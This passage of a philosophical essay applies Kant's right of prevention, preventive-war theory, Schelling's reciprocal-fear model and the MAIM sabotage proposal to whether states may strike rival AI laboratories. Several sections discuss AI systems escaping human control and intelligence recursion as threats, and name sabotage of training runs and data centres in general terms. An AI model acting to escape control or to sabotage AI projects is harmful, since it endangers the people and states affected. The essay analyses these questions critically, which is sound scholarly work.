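Kant returned to the subject in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals*. *Kant's moral philosophy and the question of pre-emptive war*, an essay in the journal Sens public, quotes the key sentences from section 56. Kant says there that another state's military preparations count as a threat and give rise to a right of prevention (*jus praeventionis*), and that a menacing growth in its power through new territory can do the same. He again uses the phrase *potentia tremenda*, but now says that a superior power injures a lesser one merely by existing, and that an attack on it is "undoubtedly legitimate in a state of nature."

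A state of nature is a condition with no common authority to settle disputes. Geismann (1996) explains in *World Peace* that Kant thought peace would be lacking there even if people followed reason instead of their inclinations, because no law defines in advance where one party's freedom of action ends and another's begins. Two AI powers could both mean well and still be unable to agree on which risks either may impose on the other.

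Kant says something similar about individuals. *Kant on Just War and ‘Unjust Enemies’* (Shell 2005) quotes section 42, where Kant writes that a person without legal protection need not wait for actual hostility and may use coercion against someone "who already by his nature threatens him". In his view, people who choose to remain in this lawless condition do each other no injustice by fighting, since whatever one may do the other may do too. On this account, the right of prevention is a liberty much like the one Hobbes described.

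Kant had already written in a footnote to his 1795 essay that a man in the state of nature harms his neighbour merely by living nearby under no law, so his position in 1797 was not simply a change of mind. According to the footnote, the neighbour may compel him either to enter a legal order or to move away. An AI developer cannot move out of range if its system could do damage anywhere in the world.

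Kant's *jus praeventionis* appears to cover preventive as well as preemptive strikes, because he mentions growing power, and a state that gains a province may be years away from attacking anyone. The English wording is a less reliable guide to what kind of attack he meant. One translation of the term refers to preventive war and another to anticipatory attack, and Geismann complains of serious errors in the English versions of Kant generally.

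### How interpreters reconcile the passages

Orend (1999), in *Kant's Just War Theory*, reads Kant as allowing war only when another state has violated a state's rights or is about to. He takes the threats in section 56 to be credible and imminent, which would permit preemptive strikes but exclude most preventive ones. But Orend adds the condition of imminence himself, and it fits badly with Kant's remark about the mere growth of power. Shell argues that Kant was less averse to force, including preemptive war, than people often suppose.

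The essay in Sens public responds to the British philosopher Roger Scruton, who saw good Kantian reasons for preemptive measures against states such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq. The essay points out that section 56 concerns a threat from a superior power rather than a weaker one, so it could more easily justify measures against the United States than against Iraq. The essay also finds Kant more pessimistic about lasting peace in 1797 than in 1795. Orend similarly reads the 1797 work as ground rules for a long transition during which wars will continue.

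Kant regarded those ground rules, including the right of prevention, as provisional, like all rights in the state of nature. Only a union of states could make such rights secure. According to Classics of Strategy, he held that in the state of nature states do each other no injustice, but that the condition is "in the highest degree unjust in itself" and they have a duty to leave it.

This reading reconciles the two passages better than the others do. In 1797 Kant describes what a state may do while no law protects it. In the appendix of 1795 he asks which maxims could belong to a public law of nations, and says such law makes sense only if states have already formed some legal association, such as a federation to keep the peace. A federation's rules could not include the right of prevention, because members who relied on that right would prolong the insecurity they had joined to escape. *The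 Law of Nations and the Problem of Supranational Coercion in Kant* likewise holds that Kant did not want peace to depend on a balance of power without legal security.

It is harder to say whether states still live in a state of nature. Orend asks whether the right to go to war has passed to the United Nations, disappeared, or stayed with states because the UN gives them too little assurance. He thinks Kant would say it has stayed with states. If Orend is right, A and B may each strike the other's laboratory, but both must also work to end the state of nature that permits this. If the UN Charter already amounts to a legal order, the right has lapsed and A cannot use section 56 to justify a strike.

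### Announcing the rule to a stronger AI power

Suppose B leads in AI, and A, which is weaker, announces the strike rule. B might speed up its work, hoping to finish a system that would protect it from A. It might hide its work by spreading its computing power over many sites and saying less about what its models can do, so A would have worse evidence for judging whether the trigger had been met. Or it might do what Kant predicted and strike first, at A's missiles and cyber units or at A's own laboratory. Any of these responses would put A in more danger.

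B might also stop, which is usually the purpose of announcing a threat. Kant did not consider this, perhaps because a state that has gained provinces cannot easily become small again. An AI project can stop, but whether stopping helps depends on what triggers a strike. If A threatens only projects above a stated limit on computing power, B can stay below the limit and will be safe if A measures accurately and keeps its word. But if A threatens whichever project is ahead, B can be safe only by falling behind, and Kant's argument applies almost unchanged.

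Computing power also resembles a state's accumulated treasure, which Kant discusses as another source of alarm. He says other states see treasure as preparation for war and may think they have to attack first, although the danger is smaller because they can seldom find out how rich a state is. Both treasure and computing power have peaceful as well as military uses. But a large data centre is harder to hide than gold, while the abilities of the models inside it are hard to observe, so B's rivals may be alarmed by what they see and unable to learn enough to be reassured.

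The formidable neighbour in Kant's example is simply the stronger state, although elsewhere he distinguishes the power of armies, of alliances and of money. The comparison with AI fails here because a country may lag in AI and still have enough nuclear weapons to make any attack on it suicidal. The state ahead in AI would then be unlikely to strike first, but it would still have reason to speed up its project and hide it. Announcing the rule might therefore do harm without causing the war Kant expected.

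If A is ahead in both weapons and AI, the argument about the formidable neighbour does not show that its announcement is wrong. But A cannot claim the right that section 56 gives a weaker state against a growing power. An American government that wanted to strike a less advanced Chinese project would have to call the project a military preparation, and China could say the same of American projects.

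Kant offers a second principle at the end of the appendix, but it gives the strike rule little support. He says that maxims which need publicity to achieve their aim agree with both right and politics. A supporter of deterrence might appeal to this principle, since a threat deters only people who have heard it. However, Kant's reason was that such maxims serve the general happiness and remove mistrust, whereas a threat works by frightening people. He also left explaining the principle for another occasion.

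Covert sabotage raises a separate objection. Kant's 1795 essay forbids states at war to use assassins, poisoners or incitement to treason, because these methods destroy the trust that states need to make peace. Kant also objected to spies, since states would go on using them in peacetime. Bribing one of B's engineers to corrupt a model would come close to what he prohibited. The MAIM proposal treats covert sabotage as a milder step, to be tried before open attack, but for Kant it might be the worse one, because B would find it harder to trust A afterwards.

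### Is a state that adopts the rule an unjust enemy?

In section 60 of the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant defines an unjust enemy as a state whose public words or deeds reveal a maxim that would make peace among nations impossible if every state followed it. His example is a state that breaks public treaties. Such a state threatens the freedom of all the others, so they may unite to take away its power to do so again, but they may not divide up its territory. Orend quotes Kant's view that rights against an unjust enemy are "unlimited in quantity or degree". The other states may use as much force as they need, but not forbidden methods such as poisoning.

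If each state judges for itself when the strike rule applies, and the trigger is a lead in AI, a state that adopts the rule fits this definition. Some state will always be ahead, so some state will always be open to attack. Periods without fighting would not be peace, because Kant defined peace as the end of all hostilities and called anything less a truce.

The answer is less certain if the trigger for a strike is loss of control, since every state could in principle keep its projects safe and give nobody grounds to strike. But if each government judges for itself, none can be sure that its neighbours consider its projects safe, and Kant would probably have called that a truce too. A treaty that set a limit and let its members act together against a violator would be quite different, because the violator would then be the state breaking a public agreement.

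Under the provisional reading, section 60 does not condemn every state that uses the right section 56 grants, even though peace would also be impossible if every state relied on prevention. A state may resort to prevention while it is trying to leave the state of nature, but it becomes an unjust enemy if it adopts prevention as a permanent policy. A therefore has a much better case if it offers B inspections and a shared limit on both laboratories than if it only threatens.

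How hard A may press that offer depends partly on how the German verb *fordern* is translated. Kant says that states can and ought to *fordern* that others join them in a constitution. Shell notes that translators sometimes write "demand" or "require", but she prefers "ask" because Kant repeatedly insisted that the federation should be voluntary. On her translation, the passage does not permit A to bomb B to make it sign.

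A could reply that B is the unjust enemy, because deeds count as well as words. If every state built systems that might escape human control, lasting peace would be impossible, or humanity might not survive. B could make the same accusation against A's laboratory. In 1795 Kant wrote that neither side in a war can be declared unjust without a judge, and in section 60 he calls the phrase "unjust enemy" redundant in the state of nature, since that condition is itself unjust. If A called B an unjust enemy and bombed its laboratory, A would be judging its own case, and other states could cite the bombing as a reason to call A an unjust enemy too.

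## Would there be more war if every state followed the rule?

A state might sincerely be willing to let rivals attack its laboratories, and so pass Hare's early test, even if general use of the rule would cause many wars. Rule-consequentialists would count those wars against the rule, because they hold that the best rule is the one that would do the most good if everyone adopted it. They have to consider how real governments would use the rule, including strikes on harmless laboratories and strikes by governments that only pretend to be afraid.

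Act-consequentialists judge each action separately. In 2004, the American judge Richard Posner argued for pre-emptive war in this way, using an invented numerical example. The economist John Quiggin replied in *Consequentialism for beginners* (2004) that perfectly rational officials could decide case by case, but that real ones tend to overestimate both the malice of foreigners and their own competence. He thought Posner's example showed the same habits, since it ignored the opponent's motives and the possibility of losing. Healy's *Invading the Moon* (2004) relayed a reader's related objection that the adversary may be making the same calculation and may attack first.

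Quiggin concluded that the case for rules discouraging war is especially strong, even when a calculation favours fighting. He believed that history supported him, because dangers had often passed without war and wars planned as quick victories had often become long ones, though he gave no count. A reader, Eve Garrard, objected that overconfidence also distorts decisions to stay out of wars, and cited Darfur and Rwanda. A government that waits can usually strike later, whereas it cannot undo an attack. But her objection has some force for AI, because waiting would also be irreversible if a rival's system escaped human control.

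### Luban's case against a general doctrine

Luban (2004), in *Preventive War*, asks whether a norm would work if states mostly followed it. He doesn't assume current behavior, because states break every norm about war, or perfect obedience, because the best norm would then be pacifism. "Mostly" means that most states comply most of the time because they believe in the norm, while a few do not, so there must also be norms for dealing with those few. Applying this test to the strike rule means imagining a world in which most governments attack only when they honestly believe that a project has met the trigger.

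According to Luban, supporters of preventive war claim that the state's security is worth defending and that fighting now is better than fighting later. He agrees with the political theorist Michael Walzer that even if both claims are sometimes true, states would do better not to act on them, because so many governments could make them so often.

A general doctrine of preventive war would permit many more wars than the law does now. When Kissinger warned about a principle available to every nation, his example was India and Pakistan, each of which would have gained a right to attack the other. Luban adds that the doctrine would permit war between North Korea and Japan, Ethiopia and Eritrea, Israel and Syria, and the two Cold War superpowers whenever one side saw a military opportunity. He concedes that other moral requirements, such as proportionality, would cast doubt on many of these wars.

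The additional wars would also depend on unusually difficult judgments. Reasonable people disagree about distant risks, and people seldom judge rationally when the stakes are very high. Even the leaders of a threatening state may not know what they will want to do in a few years. Once the war has begun, nobody will ever find out whether the danger was real. This last problem would be severe for AI, because if state A destroyed state B's laboratory, the system that might have shown whether the danger was real would never exist, and A's ministers could keep claiming that they had prevented a catastrophe.

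Luban also argues that the doctrine itself makes rivals dangerous to each other. If B may attack on the basis of a risk calculation that A cannot predict, A has a new reason to fear B, and the doctrine lets A attack B because of that fear. The same applies to B, so each becomes a lawful target of the other even though both have only accepted the rule.

All of this applies even to honest governments. Luban treats abuse of the rule by dishonest leaders as a separate objection. He does not want to overstate it, although he thinks the 2003 invasion of Iraq is an example. Better oversight of such leaders would therefore not answer his main argument.

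He also worries that war would become routine. A government that waits for an imminent attack goes to war only after an unmistakable sign that its opponent has abandoned diplomacy. A preventive doctrine lets it go to war over weapons programmes, alliances and troop deployments, which states decide on all the time. The strike rule goes further, because the decisions that alarm rivals would often be commercial. Ordinary business, such as buying chips, leasing a site near a power station or training a larger model than last year's, could become a lawful ground for attacking a company's country.

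The obvious objection is that Britain and France let Germany rearm in the 1930s and then had to fight it on worse terms. Luban takes this seriously, and would allow a narrower doctrine against rogue states. But Hitler had openly praised aggression from the start of his career, and a general policy of attacking rivals while they build up their strength would commit strong states to suppressing weaker ones indefinitely. John Quiggin doubts that even the German example supports attacking early. Most Germans and many foreigners thought the treaty that Hitler broke in the Rhineland in 1936 was grossly unfair, and an invasion to enforce it could easily have failed.

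The historical record does not settle how many more wars would occur if strikes were permitted. By the best estimate in *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, 29 per cent of the 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars were pre-emptive or preventive. The share was between 15 and 18 per cent from 1815 to 1900, and between 30 and 39 per cent after 1945. The higher share after 1945 could mean that the UN Charter's ban has restrained nobody, as a supporter of the strike rule might argue, or that the ban has mainly reduced wars of other kinds. The figures do suggest that many governments already want to fight pre-emptive or preventive wars, and permitting strikes would remove one of their reasons for holding back.

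### The fear of being struck first

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how such fears reinforce each other in a paper for the RAND Corporation, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), and in a chapter of the same title in *The Strategy of Conflict*. He imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks so, and either may fire in self-defence even though the other wanted only to defend himself.

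A simple calculation shows how a rule could tip two states from peace into war. Suppose that A faces the following costs, in arbitrary units:

| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | 10 |
| A strikes first | 3 | 3 |

If A strikes first, it loses 3 through casualties, condemnation and some retaliation, whatever B was planning. If A holds back and B strikes, A loses 10. If A thinks the chance that B will strike is *p*, its expected loss from holding back is 10*p*, so A does better to strike when *p* is above 30 per cent. Schelling's general formula gives the same limit. He compares the odds of being attacked with the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from mistakenly holding back, which here is 3 divided by 7.

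Before any state adopts the strike rule, A might put the chance of an attack at 20 per cent. A's expected loss from holding back is then 2, less than the 3 it would lose by striking, so A keeps the peace. If the rule raises A's estimate to 35 per cent, the expected loss rises to 3.5 and A strikes, even though neither state has become more aggressive or built anything new. The rule could also reduce the loss from striking, since other governments would have less reason to condemn an attack that the rule permits. If that loss fell from 3 to 1.5, A would strike at any estimate above 15 per cent, so its original estimate of 20 per cent would be enough for war.

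It is less clear that suspicion would keep growing by itself. Schelling found no gradual spiral when he modelled two rational players who both knew the risks. He gave each player a fixed probability of attacking through error or irrationality. Peace was worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. With those values, peace held as long as both probabilities stayed below 50 per cent, because each player could see that the other lacked sufficient reason to strike. If either probability exceeded 50 per cent, both attacked. In the example above, B would know that A's estimate had passed 30 per cent and would expect A to attack. If B faced the same losses, it would strike too.

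Schelling found a real spiral when he assumed that a frightened player becomes somewhat more likely to shoot and that his visible nervousness frightens the other player. An imperfect warning system has a similar effect even if the people in charge stay calm. If radar operators require less evidence before sounding the alarm, they will miss fewer attacking planes but mistake more seagulls for planes. A state that fears attack has reason to accept weaker evidence. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival reason to accept weaker evidence too.

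Intelligence agencies watching foreign AI projects would face a similar choice. A jump in a data centre's electricity use might mean that its owners have begun training a dangerous system, or that they have more customers. If A fears that B is preparing to use the strike rule, A's ministers may order an attack on evidence they would otherwise have sent back for checking. Schelling showed that two sides can both gain by making their warning systems less sensitive. But an agreement to do so would be hard to enforce, because neither side can observe what standard of evidence the other will apply in a crisis.

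His model only partly fits the strike rule. In the model, a surprise attack helps the attacker because it destroys the forces that would otherwise attack it. Bombing B's data centre leaves B's missiles intact, so A gains this advantage only if B's AI system is itself the weapon that A fears. To protect itself from a strike, A would otherwise have to attack B's missiles and cyber units, so a rule that permits strikes on laboratories could also lead to attacks on arsenals.

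Schelling's remedy was to protect each side's retaliatory weapons so that nobody gained by going first. States could similarly keep spare chips and copies of their AI models in scattered, hardened sites. In the example, if this cut the loss suffered in an attack from 10 to 5, A would strike first only if it thought an attack was more than 60 per cent likely. But these backups would make a dangerous project much harder to stop, which would defeat the purpose of the rule.

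### Dipert's simulated wars

The main evidence on the other side comes from Randall Dipert, a philosopher who once taught at the US Military Academy. In *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, Dipert (2006) accepts much the same test as Luban, that a policy of preventive war must lead to fewer wars and less loss of life when every nation practises it. He complains that critics had assumed the answer, so he tried to work it out with computer simulations.

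Dipert used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of conflict. In each round two players choose whether to attack. Whatever the other does, each gains by attacking, but both end up worse off if both attack than if neither does. In Tit-for-Tat, a well-known strategy for this game, a player begins peacefully and then copies the opponent's last move. Dipert's baseline was a noisy version, which followed Tit-for-Tat except that it started a war for no reason between 1 and 15 per cent of the time and, after attacking, stopped fighting of its own accord between 5 and 15 per cent of the time.

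The preventive strategies added a form of foresight. If the opponent was going to attack on its next move, or in some versions two moves ahead, the preventive player attacked first with a probability set between 10 and 90 per cent. It also attacked by mistake, when the opponent was not about to attack, between 1 and 20 per cent of the time. Dipert ran dozens of strategies for 500 to 1,000 rounds, repeated the runs up to ten times and averaged the results. He measured which player did better and how much destruction the two suffered in total.

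Preventive players often did better than players using noisy Tit-for-Tat, because they blunted attacks or forced the opponent into a ceasefire. With some settings, total destruction was lower than under any similar strategy that only retaliated. But when mistaken attacks rose much above 10 per cent, total destruction increased, even if the preventive player still did better than its opponent. The 10 per cent limit depended heavily on the payoffs and the other probabilities in the model.

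Dipert describes these results more confidently in his abstract than in his text. In the abstract, he says that simulations have refuted the common argument that universal policies of preventive war would mean more wars. In the text, he admits that an idealised model "does not prove conclusively" that any policy of preventive war would work in reality, though he thinks it strongly suggests that the usual presumption is misguided. The text is more accurate. A simulation in which prevention reduces destruction disproves the claim that prevention must always increase it, but Luban claims only that it would probably do so among actual governments.

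The program supplied the simulated players' forecasts, so when a preventive player acted on a true one, the opponent was in fact about to attack. Governments have no source that reliable. The forecasts also reached only one or two moves ahead. Dipert does not say how long a move lasts, but acting on knowledge of the opponent's next move seems closer to pre-empting an attack than to preventing a danger that may be years away.

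His players also survive every round. After an attack they play again, so a strategy that makes occasional mistakes can still do well on average. A war between nuclear powers might destroy both, and so might an AI system that nobody could stop. These risks make both a missed danger and a mistaken strike far worse than anything in the simulation, so they could support either side of the argument.

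In Dipert's games, the rate of mistaken attacks stays the same however often the players attack each other. Schelling's work on warning systems suggests that the rate would rise as fear grew, so a pair of states could begin under the 10 per cent limit and later exceed it. Dipert also doesn't report separate results for games in which both players used preventive strategies, and games in which only one did are weak evidence about a rule for all states. He points out that his games omit something that would help his own side, which is that a state struck first when it was about to attack would often know why and might retaliate less fiercely than his players did.

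### How many strikes would hit the wrong project?

Dipert concludes that a policy of prevention needs to be about 90 per cent accurate. Most strikes could still be mistaken at that level of accuracy, which sounds attainable for a good intelligence service.

Suppose that 1 AI project in 20 is truly dangerous, and that assessors recognise 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the rest. Frontier projects are few, but the proportions are easier to see with 1,000 of them:

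- 50 projects are dangerous, and the assessors flag 45 of these.
- 950 projects are safe, and the assessors flag 95 of these.
- If states strike all 140 flagged projects, 95 of the strikes, or about 68 per cent, hit safe ones.

The assessors did well by most standards, but safe projects were so much more common than dangerous ones that a small error rate produced more false alarms than there were dangerous projects.

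Dipert's wording allows two readings of his 10 per cent standard. These assessors just meet it if it is the rate at which a state attacks opponents that pose no danger, but they miss it by a wide margin if it is the share of preventive attacks that turn out to be mistaken. To get that share down to 10 per cent, they could wrongly flag only 5 of the 950 safe projects, an error rate of about half of one per cent. The same assessors would also reach it if half of all projects were dangerous.

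This explains part of the disagreement over strikes. Two people could agree completely about how reliable the intelligence reports are and still disagree about how many strikes would be mistaken. Someone who believes that nobody can control a superintelligent system will regard nearly every project close to building one as dangerous and expect few mistaken strikes, while someone who thinks careful developers can keep control will expect many. If the feared danger is instead that an owner will keep control of the system and use it to dominate others, states will not even agree on which strikes were mistaken.

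A rule for all states also increases the number of states judging each project. Suppose that five states each judge every project with the same skill, that their errors are independent, and that any one of them may strike. A safe project avoids attack only if all five clear it, which happens 59 per cent of the time. At least one state flags about 389 of the 950 safe projects, along with practically all of the dangerous ones, so about 89 per cent of the projects struck are safe. The errors would not be fully independent, because governments share intelligence and read the same research. But whether a project was attacked would still depend on the most easily alarmed government able to attack it.

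The assumed skill may also be too high. Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, writes that no known method can reliably predict the outbreak of wars, and recalls that experts overestimated the chance that Saddam Hussein was pursuing weapons of mass destruction in 2003. Dipert is more hopeful about intelligence. He points out that earlier governments learned of attacks on distant borders from handwritten messages that anyone could forge, and argues that satellites and intercepted communications may now give a government better evidence of a future attack than those messages gave of a past one. If those governments were justified in going to war, he reasons, a modern one with comparable evidence may be too.

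Iraq is a hard case for Dipert's optimism. He thinks it was rational in 2003 to believe that Iraq had chemical weapons. Senior figures in Saddam's regime believed it too, so well-placed spies would have reinforced the mistake. An AI project's engineers could likewise be wrong in believing that their system is safe or on the verge of a breakthrough, and a spy who accurately reported their opinion would pass on their mistake.

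### When would the strikes be worth their mistakes?

The rule could be justified even if a high share of strikes were mistaken, because stopping one dangerous project might prevent far more harm than several mistaken attacks would cause. In *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* (2005), the law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes weigh harms in this way for self-defence in general. Using a model of attacks on "rogue" states, they conclude that the law could sometimes properly allow self-defence before a threat is imminent.

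In the earlier example, with 45 correct strikes and 95 mistaken ones, the permission is beneficial overall only if a correct strike does more than about 2.1 times as much good as a mistaken strike does harm. People who fear that a superintelligent system could kill everyone will think this condition is easily met. But if a mistaken strike carries even a modest risk of nuclear war, its expected harm is enormous too. A correct strike may also do less good than it appears to, because if the owner can rebuild, the strike only delays the project.

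Dipert suggests that the case for war grows with the probability of an attack multiplied by the harm it would do and the danger of waiting, but that each of the three must also exceed some minimum. Under this formula, a tiny chance of human extinction would not justify a strike, however great the harm. He does not specify the minimum probability, though he insists that evidence making an attack merely "somewhat likely" can never be enough.

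Posner and Sykes's model also differs from the strike rule because it assumes from the start that the target is a rogue. A rule for all states has to work when A and B each consider the other the rogue, so its costs must include the attacks that each would make on the other. If an American official weighs only the benefits of striking a Chinese laboratory, the calculation is incomplete, because a Chinese official could use the same model to justify striking an American one.

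The argument so far has assumed a fixed number of dangerous projects, but permission to strike might persuade some owners to give theirs up. Dipert warns that a state which promised never to strike first would encourage an enemy to develop its weapons right up to the moment of attack. He adds in a note that such a promise would be sensible if the threat of retaliation could deter every dangerous state, but he doubts that it could. Threatening retaliation would do little to stop builders from losing control of an AI system, because it would not improve their engineering. A threat to destroy the project in advance might at least change their plans.

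Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, give this argument a firmer basis. They argue that most large, rapid shifts of power come from military investments, which a state can decide not to make. They therefore reject the view, held by many scholars, that such a shift is enough to cause a preventive war. In their model, if rivals can see an investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If a state might be able to hide the investment, it may be tempted to present its rivals with a finished weapon. Knowing this, the rivals may strike without conclusive evidence. The political scientist David Lake, replying on the blog Duck of Minerva, lists low costs of war, uncertainty about the target's programme and the effectiveness of an attack among the factors that drive the result.

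All three could be present in an AI race. A cyberattack may look cheap, a large data centre is an easy target, and rivals may know little about the models inside it. Companies also build AI for profit. A government that would readily cancel a secret weapons programme to avoid a war might find it much harder to shut down a growing industry.

More attacks would not necessarily mean more suffering. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with few weapons. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterring attacks then requires heavy arming. When attackers have a very large advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. Luban's prediction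 of frequent wars could therefore come true without producing the worst outcome, for instance if states regularly disabled each other's data centres with cyberattacks that killed hardly anyone. But a nuclear power can be hard to defeat even if its data centres are easy to disable, and its government might eventually respond to repeated sabotage with missiles.

The number of attacks would depend as much on what triggers a strike as on how severe the penalty is. B could prove it was obeying a limit on computing power by opening its sites to inspectors, which comes close to the version of Debs and Monteiro's model where everyone can see the investment. If the trigger were instead the capability of B's best model, B could not easily prove that it had nothing more advanced, and A might attack a laboratory that had already stopped.

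## Could rival states accept a mutual threat of sabotage?

Luban expected a general permission to strike early to make rivals more dangerous to each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that, for AI, a mutual threat of sabotage could keep rivals in check. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and compares it to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. On this view, no major power will dare bid for dominance if each can wreck the others' AI projects. The threat works because each state's own laboratories are also targets, since a state that faced no threat would be free to race ahead.

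### How the threat should keep the peace

The argument starts from the possibility that the only state with superintelligence could design a missile shield good enough to cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrents. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) worry more about how fast such a state could keep inventing weapons than about any one weapon. Its rivals could not rely on promises of restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would not be reassured if the United States said its system was only for peaceful use.

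They think the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely and each generation designs the next. In a Lawfare podcast by Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025), *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks imagines OpenAI going from roughly 200 researchers to 100,000 artificial ones, each working at 100 times human speed. Such a project could lead to domination by its owner or to loss of control.

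Rivals could also stop the project, at least for now. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most laboratories guard their secrets poorly, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Better defences would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on AI. Hendrycks adds that saboteurs could often disable the power plant next to a data centre instead of attacking the data centre itself.

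The threats would escalate in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. In the MIRI essay's description, the last step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The earlier steps give the rival time to reconsider and show it that worse may follow.

Because such a standoff could easily go wrong, the proposers add measures to steady it. Governments would tell each other which kinds of project alarm them and would allow some inspection. They would build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack on a power plant would not also black out a city. Hendrycks takes this idea from nuclear planners who came to prefer military bases to cities as targets. States would also avoid fortifying their projects in ways that looked like preparing to seek dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja hope these measures would keep the standoff stable for some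 years, until states could move to an arrangement they could better verify.

### Prediction, advice and norm

MAIM can be a prediction, a piece of advice or a norm. The prediction is that states will sabotage any rival that comes close to superintelligence. The advice is that governments should prepare for this by developing the means of sabotage and making the standoff safer. The norm is that each state *may* sabotage a rival's bid for dominance.

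The test of universalizability applies only to the norm, not to predictions or advice. An analyst can predict that China will attack American data centres without saying that such attacks are permissible. A consultant can, without contradiction, advise Washington to prepare cyberattacks and advise Beijing to guard against them. But anyone who says that the United States is permitted to disable a Chinese recursion must also say that China is permitted to disable an American one, unless there is a relevant difference between the two.

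In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it powerless. If so, he sees a 60 per cent chance that China would attack American AI effectively enough to cause a serious delay, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would give way. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These numbers are one analyst's guesses, and they don't depend on whether he considers the attacks legitimate.

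It is unclear which of the three the proposers meant. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complained that the original paper did not clearly separate what states will do from what they should do. A reader who defended the paper in the comments conceded that it could have been clearer, and said it recommended that states keep their AI projects vulnerable to each other. That is still advice rather than a rule permitting strikes, because a government could leave its data centres exposed to calm its rivals and still call any attack on them a crime.

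Hendrycks and Khoja go further in their reply of September 2025. They argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, so threatening to sabotage it is self-defence and can be "proportionate and justifiable". If a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation on its own, they write, disruption would "clearly be warranted". Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore asserting a norm about what states may do, and they apply it evenly. They single out no particular state, and the example of Russia's distrust makes an American project the target.

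They give better reasons for the prediction than for the norm. They expect norms to "adapt to strategic realities", and remark that few people in 1930 could have taken seriously mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But people may come to accept a practice that isn't right, and in the case of MAD they accepted a threat to retaliate. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM makes first strikes an established practice, whereas MAD kept the peace by making them pointless.

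Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison supports the prediction, since it shows that states do attack projects they fear. But it is a poor model for a mutual norm, because Iran has no matching permission to strike American projects.

### What the United States would have to accept

If an American company handed its research over to AI systems, the norm would allow China to corrupt the company's training runs, cut its power and eventually bomb the site, and the United States could not call any of this aggression. A government that intends to win the AI race would find these terms hardest to accept.

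Many American officials have wanted to win the race to AGI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite a commission that advised Congress in 2024 to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and a later federal action plan that called winning the race imperative. Hendrycks opposes such a project as extremely escalatory. He would let the United States and China compete over robots, chips and drones instead, and thinks states might later tolerate superintelligence if several of them built it together or clearly shared the benefits. Wildeford and Delaney point out that this would lock in the present balance of power, and that the United States would give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic.

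The United States would also have to leave its laboratories fairly easy to spy on. Hendrycks calls the country "basically an open book" in AI, and says that one unknown flaw in Slack, a workplace messaging program, would let Chinese spies see nearly everything going on at the leading companies. He thinks that making the companies secure against a superpower would take many years, lose them much of their workforce and make the standoff less stable. He prefers the model of the Open Skies Treaty, under which rival states let each other inspect their territory.

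A liberty to strike would not require this much. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a state hardens its project and ignores demands for talks and transparency, other states will have confirmation of its "belligerent intentions" and could justifiably consider "sober next steps". The reader who defended the original paper suggested that a state could threaten to sabotage a project just for trying to build a large underground data centre. A government that buried its chips to protect them from a third country's drones might then become a target for doing so. These additions bring MAIM close to a claim-right, under which the target has a duty to remain vulnerable to attack.

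The RAND analyst Karl Mueller argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that the superpowers were vulnerable to each other's missiles mainly because physics makes missile defence difficult, and not because they wanted to be. AI projects are vulnerable now for similarly practical reasons. If better defences become available, governments will have to choose to go without them to preserve the mutual threat, and each will have to trust the other to do the same.

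### Seeing the danger in time

A state that relies on MAIM has to know how far its rival's AI development has progressed. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can know this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Foreign agencies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can follow improvements in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American counterparts. American analysts might also overestimate China's progress if they saw it stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and concluded that it was racing to build superintelligence.

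Arnold adds that a breakthrough might come too quickly for anyone to respond, and that a dozen or more laboratories, some with several sites, would be hard for any intelligence agency to monitor. The spying is itself a provocation, because an agent who copies files to assess a project's danger also brings home secrets that could help his own country catch up, and the target cannot tell which purpose he had. That uncertainty would also add to the fear of surprise attack that Schelling described.

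Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals would improve visibility. This is a fair defence of the prediction. To defend the norm, they would have to show that states make fewer mistaken attacks with permission than without it, and the general danger of the race is not evidence of this.

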